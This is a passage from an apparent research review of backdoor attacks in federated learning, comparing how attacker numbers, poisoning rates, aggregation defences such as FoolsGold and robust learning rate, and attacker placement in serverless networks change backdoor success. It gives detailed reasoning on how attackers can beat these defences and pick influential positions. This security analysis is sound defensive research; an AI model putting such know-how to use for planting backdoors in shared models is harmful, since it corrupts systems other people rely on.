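The ratio peaked sooner as more clients were affected, and the peak was highest when half were affected. Beyond half, the ratio fell, although the backdoor did not weaken. The paper attributes this to the measurement, because with few unaffected clients left, their average becomes an unreliable reference and the poisoned updates become the norm for comparison.

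Unreliable averages cannot be the whole explanation, because an average over a few affected clients should be just as unreliable when affected clients are the minority. The measure also requires knowing which clients have poisoned data. It cannot be calculated when every client is affected, which is when the least poison was needed.

### More poison per attacker

When an attacker poisons more of its own data, it changes the content of its update but not the update's weight in the average. The extra poisoning can stop helping at a fairly low share of poisoned data. *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2022) found this limit with software agents that follow spoken-style instructions through simulated houses. Each of the 61 houses was a client, and the server drew 12 per round. The trigger was a pattern of visual noise, and the attack counted as successful if the agent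 headed toward it instead of following its instructions.

With more malicious clients, the models learned the backdoor sooner and attack success was generally higher. Poisoning a larger part of each attacker's data did not reliably help, and it lowered success for one of the two navigation models. For the other, success was highest when attackers poisoned 30% or 50% of the steps in their training routes, and about the same at 10% as at 100%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning impairs the agent's understanding of its surroundings, which makes it harder for the agent to recognise the trigger.

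Adding malicious clients and poisoning more of each one's data both eventually harmed ordinary navigation. Once 20 clients, about a third of the total, were malicious, the agent became noticeably worse at following instructions when no trigger was present. Poisoning at least half of each attacker's data lowered the rate at which the agent reached its destination by about 3 percentage points for one model and 6 for the other.

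### When most of the model is frozen

Attackers gain less from greater numbers if the clients train only a small part of the model. Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2024) studied federated transfer learning in *Let's Focus*. In this setup, the server first uses public data to train a feature extractor, the part of an image classifier that detects shapes and textures. The server then freezes it, and the clients train only the final layers, which turn those features into a class.

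Ordinary triggers succeeded only 4% to 19% of the time here, because the frozen extractor had not been trained to detect them. Arazzi and colleagues built triggers from features typical of the target class and placed them over the most important part of each image. With three attackers among ten clients, these triggers succeeded 72% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Raising the attacker share from 10% to 50% made little difference to attack success on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which consists of traffic signs, success rose from about 60% to nearly 100%. Another test used a single attacker and varied the total number of clients. Reducing the clients from ten to five doubled the attacker's share and raised success by at most about 15 percentage points. With 100 clients, the attacker's share was a tenth of what it was with ten, but success was no more than 5 points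 lower.

Arazzi and colleagues conclude that their attack is independent of the attacker share. The small change in success rate from ten clients to 100 is the better evidence for this, because rates above 60% could not have doubled. It also suggests that much of the attack's success does not depend on poisoned updates. A trigger that covers the main object with features of another class might also fool many clean models. Testing the same triggers on a model trained without attackers would show how much the malicious clients contributed.

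### What has to stay fixed when attackers are added

In most of the graph experiments, each attacker poisons a set share of their own data, so adding attackers also adds poison. In Datta and colleagues' experiment, the total amount of poison stays the same, so each attacker poisons less as the number of attackers grows. Both designs are reasonable, but the first shows the effect of adding an attacker with their own supply of poison, while the second tests whether spreading a given supply across more attackers helps the attack.

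The number of honest clients also matters. If there are one attacker and nine honest clients, a second attacker that replaces an honest client raises the attacker share to 20%, while one added to the group raises it to 18% and leaves all nine honest clients to resist the backdoor. Experimenters also need to report how often attackers take part and whether they scale their updates, since one attacker that takes part often can have as much influence as several that take part occasionally.

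The effect attackers have on one another is easiest to isolate when they all have the same complete trigger, the same target and data with a similar mix of classes. Otherwise, an added attacker may also bring a better trigger, as in Nguyen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, or a competing one. When backdoors compete, each attacker's success rate also needs to be measured separately. Three attackers on Tiny-ImageNet had an average success rate of only 32%, but one of their backdoors still worked 90% of the time.

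## How the server combines updates

When the server takes a plain average, an extra attacker with the same trigger and target pushes the model further toward the backdoor. Robust aggregation can change this effect because the server compares the clients' updates with one another before using them. An extra attacker may then swing a vote in the backdoor's favour, or may give the server a second suspicious update to match with the first.

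### FoolsGold and clients that look alike

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a rule designed to stop an adversary who joins under many false identities. It first shows that the adversary needs few identities under plain averaging. Ten honest clients each held images of a single MNIST digit, and the attackers held images of 1s labelled as 7s, with no trigger. The model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one attacker and 96.2% with two. Two attackers made up only 17% of the twelve clients, but they outnumbered the one honest client that held correctly labelled 1s.

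FoolsGold relies on the idea that attackers with a common aim send similar updates, while honest clients with different data do not. The server works out a weight for every client in each round:

1. It adds up all the updates the client has sent so far.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between the totals of each pair of clients $i$ and $j$, using the parts of the model's last layer that most affect its answers.
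3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$.
4. It makes allowance for honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ when it assesses client $i$.
5. It sets the client's weight to $u_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, then divides all the weights by the largest, so that at least one client has a weight of 1.
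6. It pushes the weights toward 0 or 1 with the formula below, and cuts off anything outside that range.

$$u_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server then multiplies each update by its client's weight and adds the results to the model. Fung and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1, so the last step in computing the weights turns any weight below about 0.38 into 0 and any weight above about 0.62 into 1.

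Suppose two attackers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and every other pair of clients has a similarity of 0.2. After step 5, each attacker's weight is 0.125 and each honest client's is 1, so step 6 removes both attackers. Now suppose a single attacker has a similarity of 0.2 to each honest client, and the honest clients have a similarity of 0.8 to one another. After step 5, the attacker's weight is 1 and each honest client's is 0.21, so step 6 removes all the honest clients and keeps the attacker.

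In Fung and colleagues' tests, larger groups of attackers were easier to stop. FoolsGold prevented an attack by 990 false clients when only ten clients were honest. With five attackers, it kept the attack's success rate below 1% on MNIST and a set of face photographs, whether each honest client held one class or every class. It did worst against a lone attacker, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with another defence.

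### A lone attacker takes over

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested FoolsGold on their graph attacks and recorded the weights for GraphSAGE on TRIANGLES with five clients. The attacker's one client received a weight of 1.00 and the four honest clients each received 0.00, as in the second example above, so the server was in effect training only on the attacker's data. Compared with plain averaging, attack success rose by about 20 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by more than 20. Some of that lost accuracy probably came from the missing honest data rather than the backdoor.

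In the distributed attack, the two attackers received weights of 1.00 each, and the three honest clients received 0.82, 0.81 and 0.78. This gave the attackers 45% of the total weight, compared with 40% under a plain average, and attack success hardly changed. On the two molecular datasets, FoolsGold slightly increased the success of both attacks and left clean accuracy about the same.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the distributed attackers escaped FoolsGold because each used a different random subgraph as its trigger, which made their updates differ. But each attacker poisoned only a fifth of its graphs, so its clean graphs also shaped its update. Since the data were non-IID, the updates may have differed mainly because the attackers held different mixes of classes. Giving every attacker the same trigger would help separate the two explanations. Xu and colleagues tried this and found the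 attack no stronger than the original, but they report no FoolsGold weights for it.

FoolsGold did no better when three of the five clients were malicious, although a larger group of attackers should have given it more similar updates to detect. Its success against 990 attackers therefore depended on how similar those attackers were. Uneven data can make attackers look no more suspicious than honest clients, as Zawad and colleagues' similarity measurements also suggest.

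### A vote on every parameter

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, proposed a rule that does not score clients at all. Under the robust learning rate (RLR), the server holds a vote on each of the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Each client votes to raise or lower parameter $i$, according to the sign of that entry in its update $\Delta_k$. The server then chooses a learning rate for that parameter:

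$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \;\;\,\eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_{k} \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{k,i})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sum is the margin of the vote, and $\theta$ is the smallest margin the server accepts. With five clients and $\theta = 3$, a vote of four to one has a margin of 3, so the server adds the average of the updates to the parameter as usual. A vote of three to two has a margin of 1, so the server subtracts the average instead.

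The reasoning is that attackers and honest clients will disagree about the parameters that carry the backdoor. If the average update moves one of these parameters toward the backdoor, reversing the update to that parameter makes the model unlearn the backdoor. For each contested parameter, the rule reverses all contributions, including those from honest clients.

For $m$ attackers among $K$ clients, Ozdayi and colleagues give the usable values of $\theta$ as $m + 1$ to $K - m$. A lower value would let the attackers pass a vote by themselves when the honest clients were evenly split, while a higher one would mean that the honest clients could not pass a vote without the attackers' votes, even if they all agreed.

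RLR worked well in its developers' own tests when 10% of clients were attackers. On Fashion-MNIST with IID data, it reduced attack success from 100% to zero and clean accuracy only from 93.4% to 92.9%. On handwritten digits split by writer, attack success fell from over 99% to zero and clean accuracy from 98.5% to 95.2%. The developers also report good results against a distributed attack by four of 40 clients.

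They then raised the attacker share on Fashion-MNIST, with 40 clients and IID data. Under plain averaging, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time at every share. RLR reduced this to zero each time, but its cost rose:

| Attackers | Usable $\theta$ | $\theta$ used | Clients that must agree | Clean accuracy, plain average | Clean accuracy, RLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (20%) | 9 to 32 | 12 | 26 | 92.9% | 89.6% |
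| 12 (30%) | 13 to 28 | 16 | 28 | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| 16 (40%) | 17 to 24 | 20 | 30 | 92.7% | 82.5% |

Attacker share had no effect on attack success here, but the extra attackers still did damage. With more of them, the server had to require wider agreement, which made it reverse more of the honest clients' learning. Ozdayi and colleagues say they may have set the thresholds higher than necessary, so part of the loss was perhaps avoidable.

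The right threshold can be hard to find. In another test on the handwritten digits, an average of about three attackers took part in each round, and the server did not turn on RLR until the model was nearly trained. With $\theta = 7$, attack success dropped from 99% to 2% but climbed back to 45% by the end of training. With $\theta = 8$, it ended at 1.4%.

### Why success fell when attackers were added

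Xu and colleagues got much worse results from RLR on graphs. With two attackers among five clients, the distributed attack on TRIANGLES succeeded about 75% of the time, more often than with no defence. With three attackers, it succeeded about 36% of the time. The single-client attack always had one attacker, and its success rate changed little between the two settings.

The defence also lowered clean accuracy on NCI1 and PROTEINS_full to around 50%, which is no better than guessing between two classes. With three attackers, clean accuracy fell by more than 25 percentage points in most cases.

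Xu and colleagues suggest that success fell because RLR can detect malicious updates more easily when there are more of them. The way RLR counts votes gives little support to this explanation. If all attackers oppose all honest clients on a parameter, the vote is three to two in both settings, and only the winning side changes. Because the margin is 1 in both, any threshold above 1 reverses the update to that parameter either way.

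Adding attackers should make the defence easier to get past if some honest clients vote with them by chance. Suppose there are five clients, $\theta$ is 3, the attackers vote together and each honest client's vote is a coin toss. Two attackers need at least two of the three honest clients to vote with them, which happens half the time. Three attackers need at least one of the two honest clients, which happens three quarters of the time.

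The size of the reversed step is a more plausible explanation. In the earlier example of push and push-back, the average change is +0.28 with two attackers among five clients and +0.52 with three. If RLR reverses both changes, the model moves away from the backdoor by 0.28 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. The larger group therefore sets back its own attack more, even though the server hasn't detected any attackers.

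This could also explain why RLR helped the two attackers. If each honest client opposed the backdoor as strongly as each attacker promoted it, the average change would be -0.2 with two attackers and +0.2 with three. RLR's reversal would turn these into a gain of 0.2 per round for two attackers and a loss of 0.2 for three. RLR should then tend to strengthen attacks that fail under a plain average and weaken those that succeed.

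The other datasets partly fit this pattern. With two attackers and no defense, the attack was weaker on TRIANGLES than on the other two datasets, and adding RLR strengthened it on TRIANGLES. On PROTEINS_full, RLR reduced success by up to 60 percentage points. On NCI1, it reduced success with GCN but increased it with GAT and GraphSAGE. A direct test would be to count the parameters the server reversed and check which way the average was moving them.

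The fall from 75% to 36% may also have little to do with the backdoor. When clean accuracy is very low, attack success may mostly reflect which class the damaged model predicts most often, as it did in Xie and colleagues' test with fully poisoned batches. The experimenters could check this by measuring how often the model predicts the target class for trigger-free graphs from other classes.

The damage can come from disagreement among honest clients. If five clients voted at random on each parameter, at least four would agree on only 37.5% of parameters. With $\theta = 3$, the server would reverse the other 62.5% even if every client were honest. Real clients agree more often than that, but uneven data reduces their agreement.

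Xu and colleagues do not report their threshold for RLR. With two attackers among five clients, the only usable value is 3. With three attackers, no value works, because the threshold would have to be at least 4 and at most 2. They acknowledge that some of their experiments had more attackers than RLR assumes. The test with three attackers therefore shows how RLR behaves outside its limits, and is poor evidence that adding attackers generally helps the defence.

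### The corrected result for FLAME

Xu and colleagues also tested FLAME, a 2022 defence that limits the influence of suspicious updates and adds random noise, but they later withdrew the result because they had implemented FLAME incorrectly. The conference version of their 2022 paper had reported that FLAME did not work against their attack. The withdrawal is in a footnote to a later version, which contains defence results only for FoolsGold.

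Xu and colleagues also tested FLAME in their 2024 paper, with different results. With two attackers among five clients, for GCN and GAT, it reduced the success of both attacks by around 10% on NCI1 and PROTEINS_full and to almost zero on TRIANGLES. For GraphSAGE, attack success rose on all three datasets and clean accuracy fell sharply. Adding more noise generally reduced both attack success and clean accuracy on NCI1 and PROTEINS_full.

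Xu and colleagues present the 2024 paper as an extension of the conference paper, but they do not mention the correction or say whether they ran the new tests with repaired code. The abstract and conclusion refer to two defences, although the paper tests three. The near-zero success on TRIANGLES shows that these results do not simply repeat the withdrawn findings, so Xu and colleagues may well have fixed the mistake. Until someone confirms this, the FLAME figures are too uncertain to count for or against the defence. They also do not include separate results for three attackers; the paper says only that these were similar.

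### How fast the honest clients learn

The server also affects whether a backdoor succeeds through the training settings it gives to clients. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, found that these settings can strongly limit a backdoor, even when the server simply averages the updates. They reviewed 15 papers on attacks and found no consistent basis for the settings used for honest clients.

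The most important of these is the local learning rate, which controls how far a client moves the model at each training step. Let $s$ be the attacker share and $\beta$ the attackers' learning rate divided by the honest clients' rate. If the two groups push in exactly opposite directions with equally steep gradients, the attackers win only when

$$s\beta > 1 - s$$

If attackers make up 10% of clients, their learning rate must be more than nine times the honest clients' rate. At 30%, it must be about 2.3 times as high, and at 50%, any higher rate is enough. An attacker that keeps its rate fixed therefore loses relative influence when honest clients raise theirs.

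Lachnit and Karame tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten clients drawn per round. Client data were mildly uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. The attack began after 1,000 rounds and lasted 200. For each learning rate used by the honest clients, they tried many learning rates for the attackers and recorded the highest success. The table shows how much these maximums fell when the honest clients' learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.5. Lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack ends for which success stays above 50%.

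| Attack | Fall in highest success during the attack | Fall in longest lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 4.3 points | 87% |
| Chameleon | 51.8 points | 100% |
| DarkFed | 41.3 points | 97% |
| FCBA | 32.3 points | 100% |

An attacker can respond by raising its own learning rate. In the experiments this did not fully cancel the honest clients' advantage, although the formula suggests it would. Lachnit and Karame think a higher learning rate also pushes honest clients toward more general patterns, which makes the model less vulnerable to a backdoor. In some of the DarkFed and FCBA tests, very high attacker rates made the whole model break down, which limited how far attackers could raise them.

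Honest clients can raise their learning rate only as far as the ordinary task allows, but a rate of 0.2 gave similar clean accuracy to 0.05 and made the attacks much less successful. The attacks also weakened when honest clients made 20 passes over their data per round instead of two. The highest success rate fell by 13 points for A3FL and by 27 to 62 points for the other attacks.

Some strong published results therefore depend a good deal on honest clients learning slowly. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. Lachnit and Karame held the rate constant at 0.02 and changed nothing else. The backdoor's average success after the attack fell by about 42% and its lifespan by up to 79%, while clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

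They also searched for one group of settings that would work against all four attacks, and allowed the attackers to adapt to it. With these settings and FoolsGold, A3FL's average success fell from 95% to 73% during the attack and from 65% to 20% afterward. Its lifespan shrank from 994 rounds to 8, and clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. Much of the effect came from the settings, which alone reduced success after the attack by 51.5 percentage points.

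Lachnit and Karame kept the attacker share at 10%, so they did not measure how much protection remains with more attackers. But their results imply that whether a given attacker share is dangerous depends on the honest clients' settings, because those settings move the break-even point. This also makes comparisons between papers unreliable. In related work, also from 2025, Dao and colleagues used their BackFed benchmark and found that popular attacks and defences do less well under standard conditions.

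### Why one half is a limit

Many robust rules assume that most clients are honest. Suppose half of the clients are malicious, and the two halves send equally consistent updates in opposite directions. The server would receive the same set of updates if the honest and malicious clients swapped roles. Without trusted data or other information about the clients, it cannot distinguish the honest half from the malicious half.

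If the server takes the median of the proposed changes to each parameter, the result is guaranteed to stay within the range of honest values while most clients are honest, but one more attacker can break this guarantee. Suppose three honest clients propose changes of -1, 0 and 1 to a parameter, and two attackers propose 10. The median is 1, which is within the honest range. If a third attacker replaces the honest client that proposed 1 and also proposes 10, the median becomes 10.

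RLR loses its guarantee more gradually. With 40 clients, the number of usable thresholds, $K - 2m$, falls from 24 with eight attackers to 8 with sixteen and 0 with twenty. Other rules fail at a smaller attacker share. Multi-Krum, which discards the updates that lie farthest from their nearest neighbours, can in theory withstand up to 33% attackers, and it failed above that level in Fung and colleagues' tests. It also did poorly on uneven data, because honest updates were more spread out than malicious ones, so it discarded the honest ones first.

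A backdoor can succeed under the median even when attackers are a minority. In Ozdayi and colleagues' main tests with 10% attackers, it succeeded 100% of the time with IID data and 82% with non-IID data. When attackers are a minority, the median keeps each parameter within the range of the honest clients' values, but a backdoor may fit inside that range because attackers can shift many parameters slightly without sending an extreme value.

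The attacker share in each round's sample also matters. If the server draws ten clients at random from a very large population, at least half of them will be malicious in about 3% of rounds when the overall attacker share is 20%, 15% of rounds when it is 30%, and 37% when it is 40%. A majority-based rule can therefore fail in some rounds even when attackers make up well under half of all clients, and a backdoor planted in one of those rounds may last into the next.

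## Where attackers sit in the communication network

FoolsGold, RLR and the median all depend on a server that receives every update. Some federations have no server, so each client exchanges models with its neighbours in the communication graph and averages them itself. This graph is separate from any graphs in the clients' data.

In each round, every client trains its own model, sends the result to its neighbours and then combines what it has received with its own:

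$$w_i^{(t+1)} = \sum_{j \in N_i \cup \{i\}} a_{ij}\, \tilde{w}_j^{(t)}$$

Here $\tilde{w}_j^{(t)}$ is client $j$'s model after local training, $N_i$ is the set of client $i$'s neighbours, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. Clients finish the round with different models, so some researchers report the average attack success over the clients, while others report it for the worst-affected client.

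An attacker's position in the network doesn't matter when all clients communicate through a server. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) point out that the server puts every client one step from every other, so a poisoned update that gets past the server reaches everyone in a single round. Most research on attacks by several clients assumes this setup. Of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, only one had no server.

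### A star of ten clients

Suppose ten clients form a star, with nine edge clients each linked only to the one at the centre. Each client averages its own model with its neighbours' models, weighting them all equally. An edge client averages two models, so an attacker at the centre has a weight of 1/2 in every edge client's average. The centre averages ten models, so three attackers at the edge have a combined weight of 3/10 there. Their updates reach the other six edge clients only through the centre, and a second averaging step halves their combined weight to 3/20.

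Honest training weakens the backdoor along the way. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, describe this with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. If $s_i(t)$ is the strength of the backdoor in an honest client $i$, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\lambda) \sum_{j \in N_i \cup \{i\}} a_{ij}\, s_j(t)$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the backdoor that a round of honest training removes. Pan and Tang set it to 0.3 in their tests.

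If attackers in the star ignore their neighbours and always send a model of strength 1, the equation settles at 0.54 in every edge client when one attacker is at the centre. With three attackers at the edge, it settles at 0.30 in the centre and 0.16 in the other edge clients. With eight at the edge, the one remaining honest edge client reaches only 0.34. One well-placed attacker can therefore have more effect than several badly placed ones, so the number of attackers alone is not enough to predict the effect.

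The equation also implies that a backdoor weakens with distance from the attacker, because each extra step adds another round of honest training and more dilution. Pan and Tang compared its predictions with measured attack success among 20 clients that trained a language model to classify sentences from medical abstracts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.49, which means the predictions put about three in four pairs in the right order. The equation is a useful but incomplete guide, as expected of a linear approximation to neural network training.

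### Three attackers among sixty clients

Syros, Yar and colleagues tested attacker placement in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023, revised 2024), using 60 clients, three of them malicious (5%). Each client had 5,200 EMNIST digit images, divided equally among the classes. Each attacker poisoned half of its images and multiplied its update by ten.

The experiments used three kinds of network. In a random network, clients are linked at random. A small-world network has groups of closely linked clients and a few links between them. In a scale-free network, a few clients, called hubs, have very many links, while most have few.

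The attackers were placed either at random or by one of four measures of a client's position in the network. Degree is the client's number of neighbours. PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, also accounts for how well connected those neighbours are. Effective network size is the number of neighbours, reduced according to how many links they have to one another, so it is higher for clients that bridge separate groups. The clustering coefficient is instead higher for clients whose neighbours are mostly linked to one another.

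On the small-world network, while clean accuracy was in the low 90s, attacks were generally about twice as successful when attackers were placed by degree, PageRank or effective network size as when they were placed at random. Once clean accuracy levelled off at 97%, the backdoor was highly successful regardless of placement. Central placement therefore made the attack faster but not much stronger in the end. The tenfold scaling probably helped reduce the difference, because it gave even a badly placed attacker enough influence to succeed eventually.

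Syros and colleagues also varied the number of attackers from one to six, choosing them by PageRank. More attackers made the attack more effective, as in most results for federations with a server. Broken links also helped the attackers, but only while accuracy was still at 80% to 90%. A client that misses some of its neighbours' updates has fewer honest updates to offset a malicious one.

An attacker may not know the whole network. In another test, the attacker could see only a fifth of the clients, mostly close to a random starting point, and had to choose its three clients from that group. With IID data, this slowed the attack, but final success was still 0.98, compared with 0.99 for an attacker that could see the whole network.

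The CIFAR-10 experiment used 30 clients, again with three attackers (10% of clients this time), who poisoned only 0.5% of their data. Attack success reached almost 100% after about 100 rounds on all three networks, and the attackers' placement again mainly affected how quickly it reached that level.

### Hubs, or simply more links

Syros and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable, because an attacker can take over the hubs. But their three networks differed in more than hubs:

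| Network (60 clients) | Links | Average neighbours per client |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 166 | 5.5 |
| Small-world | 360 | 12.0 |
| Scale-free | 576 | 19.2 |

The scale-free network had about three and a half times as many links as the random one. More links let an attacker reach more clients directly, although with less weight in each, so hubs may not be the only cause of the result.

The comparison also matched the networks by clean accuracy rather than by round. The scale-free network had not passed 95% accuracy after 200 rounds. If it was also slower to reach the lower accuracy levels, its attackers had more rounds to work in.

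On CIFAR-10, the attack became effective faster on the random and scale-free networks than on the small-world network. If the smaller networks had links in similar proportions, the number of links cannot fully explain this difference either.

Later experiments rank the networks differently. Pan and Tang compared a scale-free network, which has hubs, with a random-regular one, in which every client has the same number of neighbours. Under plain averaging, attack success with 10%, 20% and 30% attackers was 39%, 54% and 59% on the scale-free network, and 61%, 72% and 75% on the regular one. Success rose with attacker share on both networks but was lower on the scale-free one at each share. Pan and Tang do not describe any attempt to put the attackers on hubs.

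*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a server, found the highest attack success on a ring, where each client has two neighbours. With 15% attackers and no defence, attack success on the task of recognising activities from phone sensors peaked at 97.8% on the ring, about 88% to 95% on random, small-world and scale-free networks, and 65.3% on a regular network of 50 clients with ten neighbours each.

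Bouchiha and colleagues, however, report results for the worst-affected honest client, which makes a ring look vulnerable. Each client gives its own model half the weight and divides the other half among its neighbours' models, so an attacker's model has a weight of 25% in each neighbour on the ring but only 5% on the 50-client network. Clients next to an attacker are therefore affected more on the ring, while those further away may be barely affected. Averaging over clients could rank the networks differently.

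### The same five attackers in different places

Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments, from September 2026, separate the effect of hubs from that of the number of links. They used 50 clients, five of them malicious, on six networks where clients averaged roughly four to five neighbours. The attackers poisoned 20% of their MNIST digits and did not scale their updates. Client data were IID, and training lasted 30 rounds.

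Their averaging rule gives hubs less power than equal weights do. The weight on a link depends on whichever end has more neighbours:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)}$$

where $d_i$ is client $i$'s number of neighbours. In the star above, this cuts the central attacker's weight in each edge client from 1/2 to 1/10.

They also propose a way to choose attackers that scores the whole group together. If $A$ is the table of all the weights $a_{ij}$, the entry $(A^t)_{ik}$ is the weight that client $k$'s model has in client $i$'s after $t$ rounds of averaging. For a set $B$ of attackers and a set $H$ of honest clients, the average exposure over $T$ rounds is

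$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{k \in B} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (A^t)_{ik}$$

An attacker can calculate this from the network alone, without training anything. The table compares attackers chosen for high exposure with attackers chosen in three simpler ways. It gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over honest clients and five runs.

| Network | Random | Most neighbours | Spread out | High exposure |
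|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten small groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Small groups with more cross-links | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Links between nearby clients | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Scale-free | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Communities with hubs | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Well-connected core, sparse edge | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |

In the last three networks, a few clients, called hubs, have many more links than the rest. Randomly placed attackers did worst in these networks because they usually controlled clients with little influence, but carefully chosen attackers did best there. The effect of hubs therefore depends on whether attackers can choose their position, which would reconcile Pan and Tang's result with that of Syros and colleagues, who placed attackers on the hubs.

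On the scale-free network, the same number of attackers succeeded three times as often in the best positions as in random ones. The advantage of the exposure score over choosing the clients with the most neighbours is less certain, because it was about 10 points on that network and the margin of error was about as large.

An attacker's position in the network could matter less in longer training. Syros and colleagues saw its effect vanish by the time their models converged, but their attackers scaled their updates and had up to 200 rounds. Without scaling, honest clients' training may keep distant clients free of the backdoor indefinitely, as Pan and Tang's equation predicts. Running Gabrielli and Tolomei's unscaled attack for several hundred rounds would help show whether it does.

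### Whether clustering wastes attackers

*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025), which extends a 2023 conference paper, presents the method for spreading attackers out. The method draws a region around each client and picks attackers whose regions overlap as little as possible. In the study, attackers distorted their training images to lower everyone's accuracy, so the results show general damage and don't measure backdoor success.

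Piaseczny and colleagues compared attackers spread across the network with attackers placed at random and attackers placed at the clients with the highest eigenvector centrality. A client scores high on this measure if its neighbours do, and the top-scoring clients tend to be in the same dense part of the network. Most of the tests had 25 clients, a fifth of them malicious, learning to classify Fashion-MNIST images.

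On networks that link nearby clients, central attackers did by far the least damage. With IID data, final accuracy was 34.3% with central attackers, 21.4% with randomly placed ones and 20.6% with spread-out ones. On sparse scale-free networks, central attackers did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 19.3%, compared with 21.1% for random placement. Placement made little difference on random networks, where clients have similar positions.

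Gabrielli and Tolomei found much the same for backdoors. On their network of nearby clients, attackers chosen by eigenvector centrality succeeded 14.7% of the time, less than half as often as randomly chosen ones. On the scale-free network, they succeeded 39.2% of the time, about twice as often as randomly chosen ones. Clustering attackers in one region thus tends to make them less effective, because they influence the same few clients, but it can make them more effective if the cluster includes the hubs.

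In Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments, attacker position affected accuracy less than it affected backdoor success. They also ran an attack that added a large fixed disturbance to the models. Moving the attackers from random to high-exposure positions on the scale-free network raised the accuracy loss from 14.1 to 20.5 points, an increase of about 45%, while the same move tripled the success of the backdoor attack. Dilution probably matters less when the initial disturbance is so large.

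Piaseczny and colleagues found that in larger networks, a higher attacker share added little to the damage. For the same reason, this finding is weak evidence about backdoors. Many of their attacks had already brought accuracy close to 20%, and accuracy in a ten-class task cannot usefully fall below about 10%.

Clustering weakens an attack further when the attackers split a trigger among themselves. In *DBA-DFL*, the only study without a server in Lian and colleagues' review, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran this distributed attack on CIFAR-10. Success dropped significantly when the attackers were unevenly spread over the network. Distant clients may receive little of the backdoor, or only some of its parts. In the main comparison, with 10 attackers among 40 clients, the distributed attack also did worse than one that used the whole trigger. It did better when the researchers grouped the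 attackers by distance and gave each group all the parts of the trigger.

Clustering should help attackers in one situation, when each is too weak to succeed alone. In the earlier illustration of push and push-back, a backdoor fades with one attacker among ten clients and grows with two. Suppose twenty clients form two groups of ten with hardly any links between them. The backdoor would fade if two attackers were in separate groups, but it would take over one group if both attackers were in it. The exposure score misses this effect because it adds up influence without a threshold. The experiments above mostly used attacks strong enough to work from several positions at once, so they are a poor test of what a few weak attackers should do.

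### Neighbours with different data

Syros and colleagues repeated their attack on non-IID data, with Dirichlet parameters of 10, 1 and 0.1. As the data became more uneven, clean accuracy rose more slowly and the attack became more successful. They explain that fewer honest clients then hold enough correctly labelled examples of each class, so the scaled-up malicious updates outweigh the honest ones.

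This is plausible, and the lack of a server could make it worse. A client learns directly only from its neighbours, and if none of them has many examples of a class, no neighbour corrects the backdoor on that class. But the experiment made both the attackers' and the honest clients' data more uneven, and the tenfold scaling may have offset any harm this did to the attack. At a parameter of 10, the class mix already affected attack success more than whether the attacker could see the whole network.

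In Piaseczny and colleagues' tests, uneven data narrowed the gap between good and bad attacker placements, partly because accuracy was already low without an attack. On the network of nearby clients, it was only 18.7% when each client held a single class.

### Trusting neighbours less

A client without a server has to defend itself using only the models its neighbours send. The limit of one half on the attacker share then applies to each neighbourhood separately. On a ring, each client has two neighbours, so a single attacker next to it makes up half of them, however small the attacker's share of the whole network.

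Syros and colleagues first tried two existing defences on the small-world network with 10% attackers. Trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging, left attack success at 100%. Clipping shrinks any update $U$ that is longer than a limit $C$:

$$U \leftarrow \frac{U}{\max(1, \lVert U \rVert / C)}$$

A limit of 0.25 reduced attack success to 40% but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. Limits of 0.5 and 1 reduced clean accuracy less but gave little protection, and with a limit of 0.05 the model did not learn.

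Their solution used two limits, 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the client's own. After 200 rounds, attack success was 0 and clean accuracy was 96%, compared with 97% without a defence.

An example with invented lengths shows why two limits work better. Suppose a client has twelve neighbours, one of them malicious. Each honest update, including the client's own, has a length of 0.2, and the attacker's has a length of 2. Without clipping, the attacker supplies 45% of the total length. A single limit of 1 reduces this only to 29%, because it leaves honest updates unchanged and still allows the attacker's update to be five times as long as each of them. With the two limits, the attacker supplies 7%. A single limit of 0.1 would reduce the attacker's share to 8%, but it would also halve what the client learns from its own data.

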